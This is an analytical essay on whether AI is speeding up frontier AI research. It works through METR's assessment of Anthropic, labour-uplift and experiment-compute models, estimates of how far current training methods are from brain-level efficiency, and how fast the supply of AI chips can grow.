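Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed moves the estimate across the wider range, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The team was also not unanimous about the overall judgement.

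METR offers two explanations for why the figure was lower when it included all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

Unreleased models made a lasting speedup more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. The newer internal models don't fit that pattern, and including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

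METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought that other factors unrelated to AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the faster pace by October 2026 (perhaps 80%, a subjective estimate). Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

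AI was mostly helping people do research and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding is about a company that expects to get more chips, so it doesn't rule out a bottleneck in a takeoff on existing chips.

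Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact nonpublic information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and the analysis of bottlenecks, the data that would best show which input was scarce.

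Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In August, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Because both organisations used Anthropic's data, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

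### How much faster would researchers have to be?

Doubling overall progress requires researchers to become much more than twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much faster. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

The calculation starts with effective compute. Part of its growth comes from training compute, which did not speed up, so algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. If algorithms normally provide two thirds of progress, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast:

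2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 × 1 = 2

If they normally provide half, they have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2–3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. Cotra gives the two equal weight and assumes that AI affects only labour. She measures this effect as labour uplift, which is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to achieve what they achieve with it. For algorithms to improve 2–3 times as fast, the uplift has to be the square of that, or 4–9 times. An uplift of 9 is worth more than having nine times as many researchers, because the larger group would partly duplicate each other's work.

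Ryan Greenblatt uses a slightly different formula in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

pace of algorithmic research = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

This is the Cobb–Douglas function from the discussion of labour and experiments, with slightly more weight on labour. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute, or the reverse, somewhat plausible. If algorithms normally provide two thirds of progress and experiment compute stays on its old trend, METR's range implies these labour uplifts:

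| Overall pace | Pace of algorithmic progress | Uplift if labour's exponent is 0.7 | If it is 0.55 | If it is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45 times | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 2.0 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 2 times | 2.5 times | 3.7 | 5.3 | 21 |
| 3 times | 4 times | 7.2 | 12 | 100 |

In April 2026, Anthropic itself put the requirement much higher. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which described the model's abilities and risks, reported a productivity uplift of 4 times, based on a staff survey. It estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times as large, or about 40 times. In Greenblatt's formula, that corresponds to a labour exponent of only about 0.25, which would make experiments by far the scarcer input.

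By November, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which requires AI to double the pace of progress. Even its staff did not report an uplift near 40. The company had probably overestimated how scarce compute was, unless experiment compute had also grown unusually fast.

Cotra adds that the required uplift rises over time, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research inputs grow about threefold a year. If that growth sustained the old pace of algorithmic progress, sustaining 2.5 times that pace would require inputs to grow 3^2.5, or about 16-fold, a year. New staff and chips still provide a factor of three, so AI has to provide the remaining factor of about five each year.

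With a labour exponent of 0.55, the labour uplift would then have to grow about 20-fold a year. An uplift of 5.3 would have to reach about 11 after three months, close to Cotra's rough estimate of 10 for today, and exceed 100 after a year. Nobody reports an uplift above 100, which fits METR's view that AI became the main cause only recently. Part of the growth could also have come from running more experiments.

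### How fast do researchers think they are?

In October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model sped up their work about 12 times, on average. Cotra notes that this is close to 10. But the figure comes from informal polls on the messaging service Slack, where employees voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. In Greenblatt's formula, a 12-times speed-up would make overall progress about three times as fast, the top of METR's range. The polls could still be right if ideas have become harder to find, as Cotra argues.

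People often work faster without producing proportionally more of value. Participants in METR's (2026) survey of AI use reported a median threefold gain in speed, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. People also use AI for tasks they would not have bothered to do without it. Greenblatt had similar doubts about the fourfold figure in Anthropic's survey, partly because the company published almost nothing about its methods. His best guess for Mythos Preview was about 1.55-fold.

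A count of finished code avoids asking people how fast they feel. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on coding and that AI helps with nothing else:

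labour uplift = 8^0.5 = 2.83

The uplift hardly depends on how well extra code can replace other research work. It is 2.75 if code is a poor replacement (an elasticity of 0.5) and 2.91 if it is a good one (an elasticity of 2). In the first case, researchers would shift their time away from coding, so AI would have to make each hour of coding about 23 times as productive for them to produce eight times as much code. In the second, they would spend more time coding, and a gain of 4.8 times per hour would be enough.

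The eightfold rise also rules out a strict bottleneck within the researcher's own work, unless much of the extra code contributed little. If every piece of useful code needed a fixed amount of thinking and discussion, even instant coding would free only half the working day. Researchers could then do twice as much thinking, and so produce at most twice as much useful code.

AI may also write longer code for the same function. An early METR trial suggested that the code is about 1.8 times as long, with wide uncertainty. Correcting for the extra length and allowing for smaller gains on important code lowers Kwa's estimate to about 1.8–2.1.

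| Evidence | What it describes | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| METR survey | Value of participants' work in March 2026 | 2 times |
| Anthropic staff survey | Output with AI in March 2026 | 4 times |
| Greenblatt | Labour uplift from Mythos Preview | 1.55 times |
| Kwa | Labour uplift from coding agents by mid-2026 | About 2.5 times |
| Anthropic Slack polls | Speed at own work in October 2026 | 12 times |

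The figures describe different things and different models, so they don't form a trend. Kwa's estimate also counts only help with coding. Still, if experiment compute had stayed on its old trend, an uplift of 2.5 by the middle of the year would explain an overall pace of only about 1.4 times. A doubling by October would require the uplift to have risen very quickly over the summer, or experiments to have increased too.

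### Did experiment compute grow too?

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that experiment compute did grow. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. But Epoch AI found that final training runs account for only a minority of companies' spending on research compute, and the rest can grow faster than spending on those runs.

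When AI makes researchers more productive, each additional experiment becomes more valuable too. In Greenblatt's formula, the value of more experiment compute is proportional to (labour / compute)^0.55. If the labour uplift is K and the price of compute stays the same, it pays to keep buying until the company also has K times as much compute. Algorithmic research then speeds up by:

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

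On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of this gain and compute 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% that METR attributed to AI. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, AI's share falls to 44%. Research compute accounts for 36% and other causes for the remaining 20%.

If experiment compute grows 2.5-fold relative to its old trend, a labour uplift of 2.5 is enough to make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, which doubles overall progress. Without the extra compute, doubling overall progress takes a labour uplift of 5.3.

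The difference between labour uplifts of 2.5 and 12, both compatible with the doubling at Anthropic, matters even more for a takeoff on existing chips. Training compute would no longer grow, so algorithms would have to provide all the progress. With a labour uplift of 2.5 and the same experiment compute, algorithms would improve 2.5^0.55, or about 1.7, times as fast. If algorithms normally provide two thirds of progress, the overall pace would be only about 1.1 times what it was before AI helped. With an uplift of 12, it would be about 2.6 times the earlier pace.

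Remarks by Anthropic's staff support Tadepalli's argument. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try far more. Another said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Testing more ideas usually requires more chips, unless each test becomes smaller. These few remarks don't show how much compute the extra experiments used, but they suggest the scarce input was starting to change.

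### What if extra compute gets more expensive?

Tadepalli's main calculation assumes that a company can buy each additional unit of research compute at the same price. In reality, the company has to outbid other buyers, or take chips away from training and customers. Suppose the cost of one more unit is proportional to C^e, where C is the amount of research compute and e is zero if the price is constant. A company that balances cost and benefit will then increase its compute by:

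K^(0.55 / (0.55 + e))

AI's share of the combined effect of labour and compute is:

(0.55 + e) / (1 + e)

The table uses a labour uplift of 5. The last column shows 80% of AI's share, as Tadepalli does, to allow for other causes.

| Rise in marginal cost when compute doubles | Best increase in research compute | AI's share of the combined effect | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
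| None | 5 times | 55% | 44% |
| 1.5 times | 2.2 times | 72% | 57% |
| 2 times | 1.8 times | 78% | 62% |
| 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 81% | 64% |
| 4 times | 1.4 times | 85% | 68% |

Even a moderate rise in cost moves AI's share well above one half. Barlark reports the same threshold from Tadepalli's post, where AI reaches 80% of the combined effect only if marginal cost rises about 2.5 times with every doubling. That would match METR's figure for the whole acceleration if METR's remaining 20% were mostly research compute.

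Information about actual prices is limited. Epoch AI notes that the leading companies don't use most of the world's AI compute, so Anthropic and OpenAI have been able to expand their compute faster than the total supply has grown. This supports the view that the price of compute stays fairly stable when a company buys modestly more of it. But within a few years the leading companies may use a much larger share, and their growth would then depend more closely on how many chips the world produces.

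A stable price is less plausible for the large increases in compute that Tadepalli's model requires. Kwa says compute is tripling every year. If research compute had been growing at that rate, a further 2.5-fold increase would mean 7.5 times as much within a year, and a 5-fold increase would mean 15 times as much. A company can't get that many chips quickly by cancelling final training runs if those runs use as small a share of its research compute as OpenAI's did in 2024. So Tadepalli's 44% is probably too low, although some of the acceleration very likely came from more experiments.

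Tadepalli considers the objection that Anthropic may have been slow to move compute into research. For AI to account for 80% of the combined effect, the company would have had to make less than a third of the best adjustment. With a labour uplift of 5, that means increasing research compute about 1.6-fold instead of 5-fold. Tadepalli thinks a company that watches its compute so closely would not have been this slow. But a shortage of chips could produce the same small increase, however closely the company watches its compute.

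If labour and compute are complements, the share due to AI is lower, because more labour makes experiments especially valuable and the company buys more compute even at a high price. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share would stay below 75% even if marginal cost rose fourfold with each doubling.

A final check compares what companies spend on labour and compute. In a Cobb–Douglas formula, a company that spends its research budget efficiently divides it between the two in proportion to their exponents. Tadepalli points to Epoch AI's estimates that staff cost less than research compute, which would put labour's exponent below 0.55 and reduce AI's share further. But Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other spending. The compute estimates also include the chips that run AI coders, although those chips provide labour in Greenblatt's formula.

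The dispute is partly about what counts as a cause. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited AI with the effect of extra experiments because Anthropic would have had little reason to run them without AI. That is a reasonable way to explain the past year, but a forecast of a takeoff on a fixed stock of chips has to separate the effect of AI from that of the extra experiments, because AI could no longer lead the company to buy more compute. Decisions about regulation also require separating them, because a limit on research compute would slow progress more if experiments contributed a lot.

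### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported

At OpenAI, research labour has been using more compute. The share of research compute used for AI coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. Because a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, and it can grow 100-fold again only if it is still 1% or less.

Using chips for coding leaves fewer for experiments, but this slows research only slightly at first. If experiments had been using all research compute and coding then took 10% of it, Greenblatt's formula implies that research would slow by about 5%. A labour uplift of only 1.1 would make up for this. If coding took half, the uplift would have to be about 1.8. OpenAI's decision to use more chips for coding suggests that it considered the extra labour worth the loss of some experiments, though the size of that loss can't be worked out from the growth rate alone.

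In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google DeepMind attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment.

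The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more credit a few weeks later. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) describes AI helping researchers design models, adjust settings, generate training data and find errors. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that this process runs without people.

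The two statements can both be true if, as Naam suggested, companies need better AI just to keep their old pace. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but they offered different trade-offs between speed and depth, so the number of releases is weak evidence of faster progress. The October index is better evidence because it measures capability, although it may not reflect changes since then.

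Better figures on compute could resolve much of the disagreement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers report how they allocate compute, how much research AI performs and how well people can oversee AI agents. It also gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures, which the company plans to let outside evaluators verify. But during METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety.

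Tadepalli asks how much faster experiment compute grew after AI began to help. Answering that would take figures from both before and after October 2025, not a single snapshot, with compute for AI coders listed separately from compute for experiments. An uplift of 5 or more becomes much easier to believe if experiment compute stayed on its old trend. If it grew two or three times faster than that trend, a much smaller uplift could explain the same progress.

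### What a delay in pretraining would cost

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, though smaller-scale research continues. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

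A rough calculation shows why the effect could be so small. A training run that starts six weeks later can use the algorithms that researchers find in the meantime, and perhaps more chips. Until it starts, the company can use the run's chips for experiments. If the run would have taken 10% of the company's research compute, other research gets about 11% more compute. By Greenblatt's formula, algorithms then improve about 5% faster, which adds roughly two days' worth of progress over the six weeks.

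The delay also makes Anthropic's researchers wait longer for a stronger model to help them, which this calculation leaves out. That wait matters more as AI does more of the research. The forecast comes from a forecasting model, so it isn't independent evidence that experiments matter more than final training runs. But if it is roughly right, a company that wanted to slow its progress substantially would also have to limit its experiments or the AI systems that help run them.

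## How far are today's methods from the best that existing chips could run?

If a common estimate of the brain's computing power is right, training a frontier AI model takes hundreds or thousands of times as many operations as a human brain performs by adulthood. This suggests that existing chips could run much better learning methods than those in use today. But the size of the gap is very uncertain, and nobody knows how to build such methods.

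How much today's methods can still improve limits what any insight can achieve without new chips. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. If the best possible method needs a tenth of today's training compute, even a perfect AI researcher could gain only about one year's worth of that growth, compared with about six years' worth if it needs a millionth.

The room left for software to improve also affects how long progress can accelerate. In Davidson and Houlden's simulations, the return to research starts at a median of 1.2 and falls by an equal amount with each tenfold improvement, reaching zero at software's limit. Progress stops accelerating when the return drops below 1, which happens a sixth of the way to the limit. If software could improve by eleven orders of magnitude, progress would accelerate for about the first two.

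### Comparing a training run with an upbringing

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four estimation methods. In his summary for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he considers it "more likely than not" that 10^15 operations per second are enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. One H100 chip can perform about that many.

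One of the four methods counts signals between brain cells. Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, goes through it in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023):

synapses (10^14 to 10^15) × signals per second (0.1 to 1) × operations per signal (1 to 100) = 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second

A thirty-year upbringing lasts about 10^9 seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 operations per second performs about 10^24 operations in that time. Across the range of estimates for the brain's speed, the total is between 10^22 and 10^26.

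In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov estimates that an H100 running at 40% of its capacity performs 10^21 operations a month. He counts each newer GB200 chip as five H100s.

| Training run | Operations | Multiple of an upbringing | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s for three months | 3 × 10^26 | 300 | 3 to 30,000 |
| 100,000 GB200s for three months | 1.5 × 10^27 | 1,500 | 15 to 150,000 |
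| Run that Davidson and Houlden assume for AI able to automate AI research | 10^28 | 10,000 | 100 to 1 million |

At Nesov's rate, a single H100 would need about 83 years to perform 10^24 operations, and 100,000 of them would need about seven hours.

People are also more sample-efficient than models, meaning they learn from far fewer examples. Davidson and Houlden count one data point per second of life, or 10^9 in thirty years. Under the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per weight, a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations would use about 32 trillion tokens, roughly 30,000 times as many. But the brain performs about 100 times as many operations per data point as that model would, so its overall advantage in compute is a factor of 300. The count is crude, since a second of sight and sound contains much more information than one word. Still, it suggests that an AI could become more sample-efficient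 by using more compute on each example.

Training also gives a language model some knowledge of nearly every subject people have written about, whereas an upbringing gives a person a few specialities. On that basis, the table overstates how wasteful current methods are.

### Evolution and culture

Evolution shaped the brain's structure and learning rules, and the estimate of 10^24 operations for one lifetime leaves out that search. Byrnes describes a school of thought that compares the brain to a learning algorithm trained over millions of lifetimes. Even one million lifetimes would take 10^30 operations, about 3,000 times as many as the first run in the table. By this count, today's methods are already more efficient than the process that produced people.

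Byrnes mostly rejects this view. He thinks a small team could work out the necessary details of brain structure by trial and error. Davidson and Houlden point out that the genome holds at most about 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes, so the brain's learning algorithm can't be longer than that. If someone discovered an equally good algorithm, nobody would have to repeat evolution's search to use it.

The objection is therefore stronger as an argument that such an algorithm is hard to find. If testing each candidate took as much compute as a full upbringing, 100,000 H100s could test about 100 a month, and a million tests would take more than 800 years. Researchers would need tests that used much less compute, or a good idea of where to look.

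The estimate also leaves out culture. A scientist starts with a language, mathematics and the recorded work of many generations, and would achieve little without them. But AI can learn from the same books, so counting the work of producing them would not change the comparison much. People can also create some culture themselves. Byrnes gives the example of Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children developed without having learned a grammatical language from adults, though it took a community of them.

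### The case for a large overhang

Some people concerned about AI have argued for developing it quickly to avoid a hardware overhang, a surplus of chips ready for any new algorithm. They reasoned that if the smartest AI always needed most of the world's chips, no single discovery could suddenly produce thousands of fast copies.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this argument in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of AI. They expect intelligence to have thresholds, like the one that separated human abilities from those of other apes. An AI that took up much of the world's computing power might be just clever enough to find algorithms that let a thousand smarter AIs run on the same chips. As evidence that there is room for improvement, they note that a data centre uses as much power as a small city, while a person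 uses roughly 100 watts, about as much as a large light bulb.

The energy comparison is weaker evidence of waste than it seems, because a data centre can do the work of many brains. Nesov quotes an estimate that 200,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips need about 150 megawatts, as much as 1.5 million people. At full capacity, those chips perform as many operations per second as 130,000 brains, on Carlsmith's estimate. For the same number of operations, they use only about 12 times as much energy as people. The evidence would be strong if one AI of human ability needed the whole data centre, but today's models run in many copies at once.

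Yudkowsky and Soares also expect an overhang if training takes much more compute than running the finished AI, because the chips become available when training ends. Under Davidson and Houlden's assumptions, chips that perform 10^21 operations per second would finish a training run of 10^28 operations in about four months, and could then run a million AI systems, each using as much compute as a brain. In practice, companies have used only a small share of their research compute for final training runs, so the chips freed at the end would add little to those they already had. The larger overhang would come from running a better algorithm on all of their chips.

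Its size depends on how much compute each AI needs:

| Estimate for an AI of human ability and speed | Operations per second | Copies on 100,000 H100s at full capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, as an upper bound | 10^14 | 1 million |
| Carlsmith | 10^15 | 100,000 |
| Median forecast on the website Metaculus, which Byrnes cites | 3 × 10^17 | About 330 |

Byrnes thinks the true requirement is well below his bound, because an AI could use the brain's methods without simulating its cells. A computer takes far longer to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying two numbers than to multiply them directly. Similarly, a programmer needed a computer with a clock 1,000 times as fast as a 1990 games console's to imitate the console perfectly, though less faithful imitations had run well on computers only about eight times as fast. Byrnes reduces his estimate by perhaps a factor of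 100 for this reason, though he says he offers no justification for the number. He gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC from 2023 could run an AI with the abilities of the mathematician John von Neumann.

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes extends this claim to training. He expects a new, brain-like method to need about one gaming graphics card to learn from scratch, and a thousandth of the compute that companies used to train language models in 2022. His earlier figures are consistent with this. At 10^12 operations per second, thirty years of learning take 10^21 operations, which the card in that PC could perform in about four and a half months at full speed. If he is right, the world already has far more chips than a takeoff would need.

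He says his guess rests largely on opinions about what the brain computes. Memory is one reason for doubt. Byrnes thinks a brain stores at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, which would fit on a single gaming card. If an AI instead needed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, the data would fill the memory of more than a thousand H100s. A reader commenting on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that signals in the brain are sparse and that graphics chips run neural circuits very differently from the brain. Most synapses are inactive at any moment, so a chip must either calculate with all the connections or fetch the few active ones from memory, which can take longer than the calculation.

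### The case that little room is left

Moving data is also central to *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) by Tim Dettmers, who researches efficient AI at the Allen Institute for AI. He objects to treating computation as an abstract idea. Smaller transistors have greatly reduced the resources needed for arithmetic, but the resources needed to move data rise with the square of the distance. Most of a modern chip's area is therefore memory. Manufacturers could easily fit many more arithmetic units on a chip, but they couldn't supply them with data fast enough to make them useful.

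On this view, a good model design has to suit the hardware. A transformer alternates between computing on nearby information and gathering information from further away. Dettmers considers this design close to the physical optimum, and thinks even a superintelligence couldn't improve it meaningfully. Like Naam, he expects steady progress to take exponentially growing resources, because ideas within a field overlap. He thinks an AI working on its own design would mostly fill gaps in what is already possible.

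He also argues that graphics chips stopped improving much in performance per dollar around 2018, and that later gains have come from features manufacturers can add only once, such as calculating with 16-bit, then 8-bit, then 4-bit numbers. In December 2025 he expected only one or two more years of useful scaling.

Dan Fu, who leads kernel work at Together AI, published a reply that month. According to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and running a trained model often uses less than 10%. Perfect software could therefore make training up to five times as fast and running a model more than ten times as fast. Fu adds that current models were trained on older chips, so they don't yet reflect what the newest clusters can do.

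These one-time gains amount to about one order of magnitude, whereas the brain comparison suggests two to four. Even if Fu is right, running current methods perfectly would not make them learn as efficiently as people do.

Dettmers's argument has a similar gap, because a transformer may make nearly ideal use of a chip and still need far more operations than another method to learn the same thing. His comparison with biology doesn't address this. He argues that food limits the size of primate brains, and that a pregnant woman could not feed two larger ones. But this limits how large a brain can grow, not how well a brain of a given size can learn, and a data centre doesn't depend on food.

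Dettmers's own experience shows how much simple software fixes can add. In another post, he describes a model with 8 billion weights that solved almost none of SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. The model often copied function names incorrectly. Matching each wrong name to the closest real one raised its success rate to 7%. Repairing incomplete commands raised it to 14%, and further changes raised it to 24%, about the same as GPT-4o. Dettmers could fairly call this filling a gap, since the small model only caught up with what other models could already do.

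The acceleration at Anthropic is evidence against the plateau Dettmers expected. He and Fu later debated their essays on a podcast. The summary of that episode, *The End of GPU Scaling?*, lists designs beyond the classic transformer among the developments to watch and says some are already in use. Dettmers's essay had predicted very small gains from such designs.

### Adding up the possible improvements

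In their paper for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden estimate the remaining room for improvement in two steps, starting with the efficiency gap between AI training and human learning. They assume that the AI that automates AI research takes 10^28 operations to train and does as much research per operation as a human expert's brain. On these assumptions, they estimate that human learning is 10,000 times as efficient as AI training, with an uncertainty range of 100 to a million times.

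The second step asks how much better than a person an ideal learner could be.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain |
|---|---|
| Much more training data for a brain-sized learner | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Spending all learning time on relevant subjects | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the traits of the most able people | 3 to 10 times |
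| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The brain's physical constraints include slow signals and an inability to reuse the same weights in different places. Each synapse also has to adjust using only local information, whereas AI training can update a whole network at once. But chips have constraints too, and nobody could redesign them to suit a new algorithm during a short takeoff.

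The gains multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden reduce the upper figure to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 from the first step gives a total of 6 to 16.

The largest item, training a smaller model on more data, is also one of the most doubtful. According to the Chinchilla rule, a learner with as many connections as a brain should see about two million times as many data points as a person does. A calculation based on that study found that a smaller model with more data could match the brain with about 30,000 times less compute. Taken literally, that means about 3 × 10^19 operations would be enough, fewer than the original transformer experiments used in 2017. No model of that size learns nearly as well as a person, so the rule for transformers can't describe the brain. A brain-like method might still benefit greatly from more data,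 but nobody has measured how much.

The total would still be at least five orders of magnitude without this item, but the other ranges are mostly guesses too. Davidson and Houlden call the distance to the limit a "massive remaining uncertainty" and note that the gains would be much bigger than any on record. The fastest gain they cite is a hundredfold in three years.

Their estimate is also about how capable an AI could become with a fixed amount of training compute. They expect far less room to reduce the compute needed for a given ability, because even a perfect method must perform some minimum number of operations. So a gain of ten orders of magnitude would not let a company train today's best model on a ten-billionth of the chips used now.

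### One new method or many small improvements?

The effects of a given total gain would depend heavily on how quickly it arrived. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), also by Byrnes, cites three estimates that the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. At that rate, a 10,000-fold gain would take about eight years. AI that made research ten times as fast could shorten this to less than a year, if the available chips could run enough experiments and ideas didn't get harder to find. A single new method could bring the whole gain as soon as someone trained a model with it.

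Byrnes expects something close to this. He thinks that once a brain-like method produces anything impressive, superintelligence might take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research and zero to two calendar years. Training runs would last perhaps a couple of weeks. AI would not have to improve itself, so the return to research would matter much less than it does in the economic models. Davidson and Houlden also make an exception for such a discovery. They think 30 years of progress in one year is out of reach without a "major paradigm shift".

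A single method would also weaken the advantage of companies with many chips. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of organisations and individuals could train a superintelligence once the method was known. Records from leading companies might give little warning, because the decisive work could consist of small experiments on a method that still performed worse than language models.

Gundlach and colleagues traced the largest past gain to the transformer, which is some evidence that a single advance can be large. But most of that gain appeared only as companies used much more compute, which took years. A new method that followed this pattern would not transform AI immediately, although companies could scale it up faster now because they have many more chips.

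Another objection, which Byrnes associates with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that developers would use easy advantages, such as extra speed and copies, to make up for an AI's weaknesses before it reached human level. Those advantages therefore couldn't all arrive at once afterwards. Byrnes replies that a gradual takeoff requires some obstacle that is slow to remove, and that he can't think of one. This is weak evidence that none exists, since nobody has yet built such a system and run into its problems.

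He also expects people to find the new method, with language models as useful tools. That looks less certain after 2026, when AI produced proofs of VP ≠ VNP and the Unique Games Conjecture. But a new learning method has to be tested in training runs, while a computer can check a proof without training anything.

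## How quickly could the supply of chips grow?

Hardware limits a short takeoff more tightly than a long one. The world's AI computing capacity roughly triples every year, so a takeoff that lasted a year would end with about three times the compute it started with, and AI could raise that figure only modestly in that time. Over five or ten years, AI could do far more to increase the supply by designing better chips, helping to build factories and earning the money to pay for them.

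### Growth at today's pace

Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes:

ln(10) / ln(3.3) = 1.93 years, or about 23 months

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a newer, lower figure from November 2026, which found that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take 29 months. The figure counts only calculations with 8-bit numbers, so it may be lower because the measure is different rather than because growth has slowed.

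| Length of takeoff | Growth in compute at 3.3 times a year | At 2.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 1.6 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 2.6 times |
| 2 years | 11 times | 6.8 times |
| 5 years | 390 times | 120 times |

In Davidson and Houlden's simulations, three years of AI progress meant about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. If that increase happened in one year, new chips would supply a factor of about 3.3 and software would have to supply the remaining 300. A company with 3.3 times as much compute could still run 3.3 times as many AI researchers and give them 3.3 times as much compute for experiments. Simulations with a fixed stock of chips leave out this gain.

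According to the same November finding, the capacity to run AI agents grows by a factor of 4.6 a year, measured by an index that also counts memory and communication between chips. The number of AI agents doing research could therefore grow faster than the supply of compute for their experiments.

Part of the growth comes from better chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that performance per chip has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015. If that rate still holds, the number of chips has to double each year to account for the rest.

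### How long each step takes

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of fast memory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the logic dies and assembles the parts, and three companies make most of the memory. Finished chips then need a data centre and electricity. The supply of usable chips can grow only as fast as the slowest of these steps.

The table's figure for chip design comes from Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. The figures for new factories and memory come from CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by a Washington think tank. The others are Epoch AI estimates from 2025.

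| Step | Lead time | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a chip | 18–24 months, or less than a year with AI | 2026 |
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | About 6 months | 2025 |
| Upgrading a chip factory | About 2 years | 2025 |
| Building a new chip factory | 2–4 years, sometimes longer | 2026 |
| Expanding memory production | Several years | 2026 |
| Building a data centre | 1–2 years | 2025 |
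| Building a very large power plant | 2–3 years | 2025 |

Companies can do some of this work in parallel, and can speed it up when it is urgent. For example, xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Chip factories are harder to speed up, because upgrading one requires machines, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, that take 12–18 months to arrive. Engineers then have to install the machines and raise the share of chips that work.

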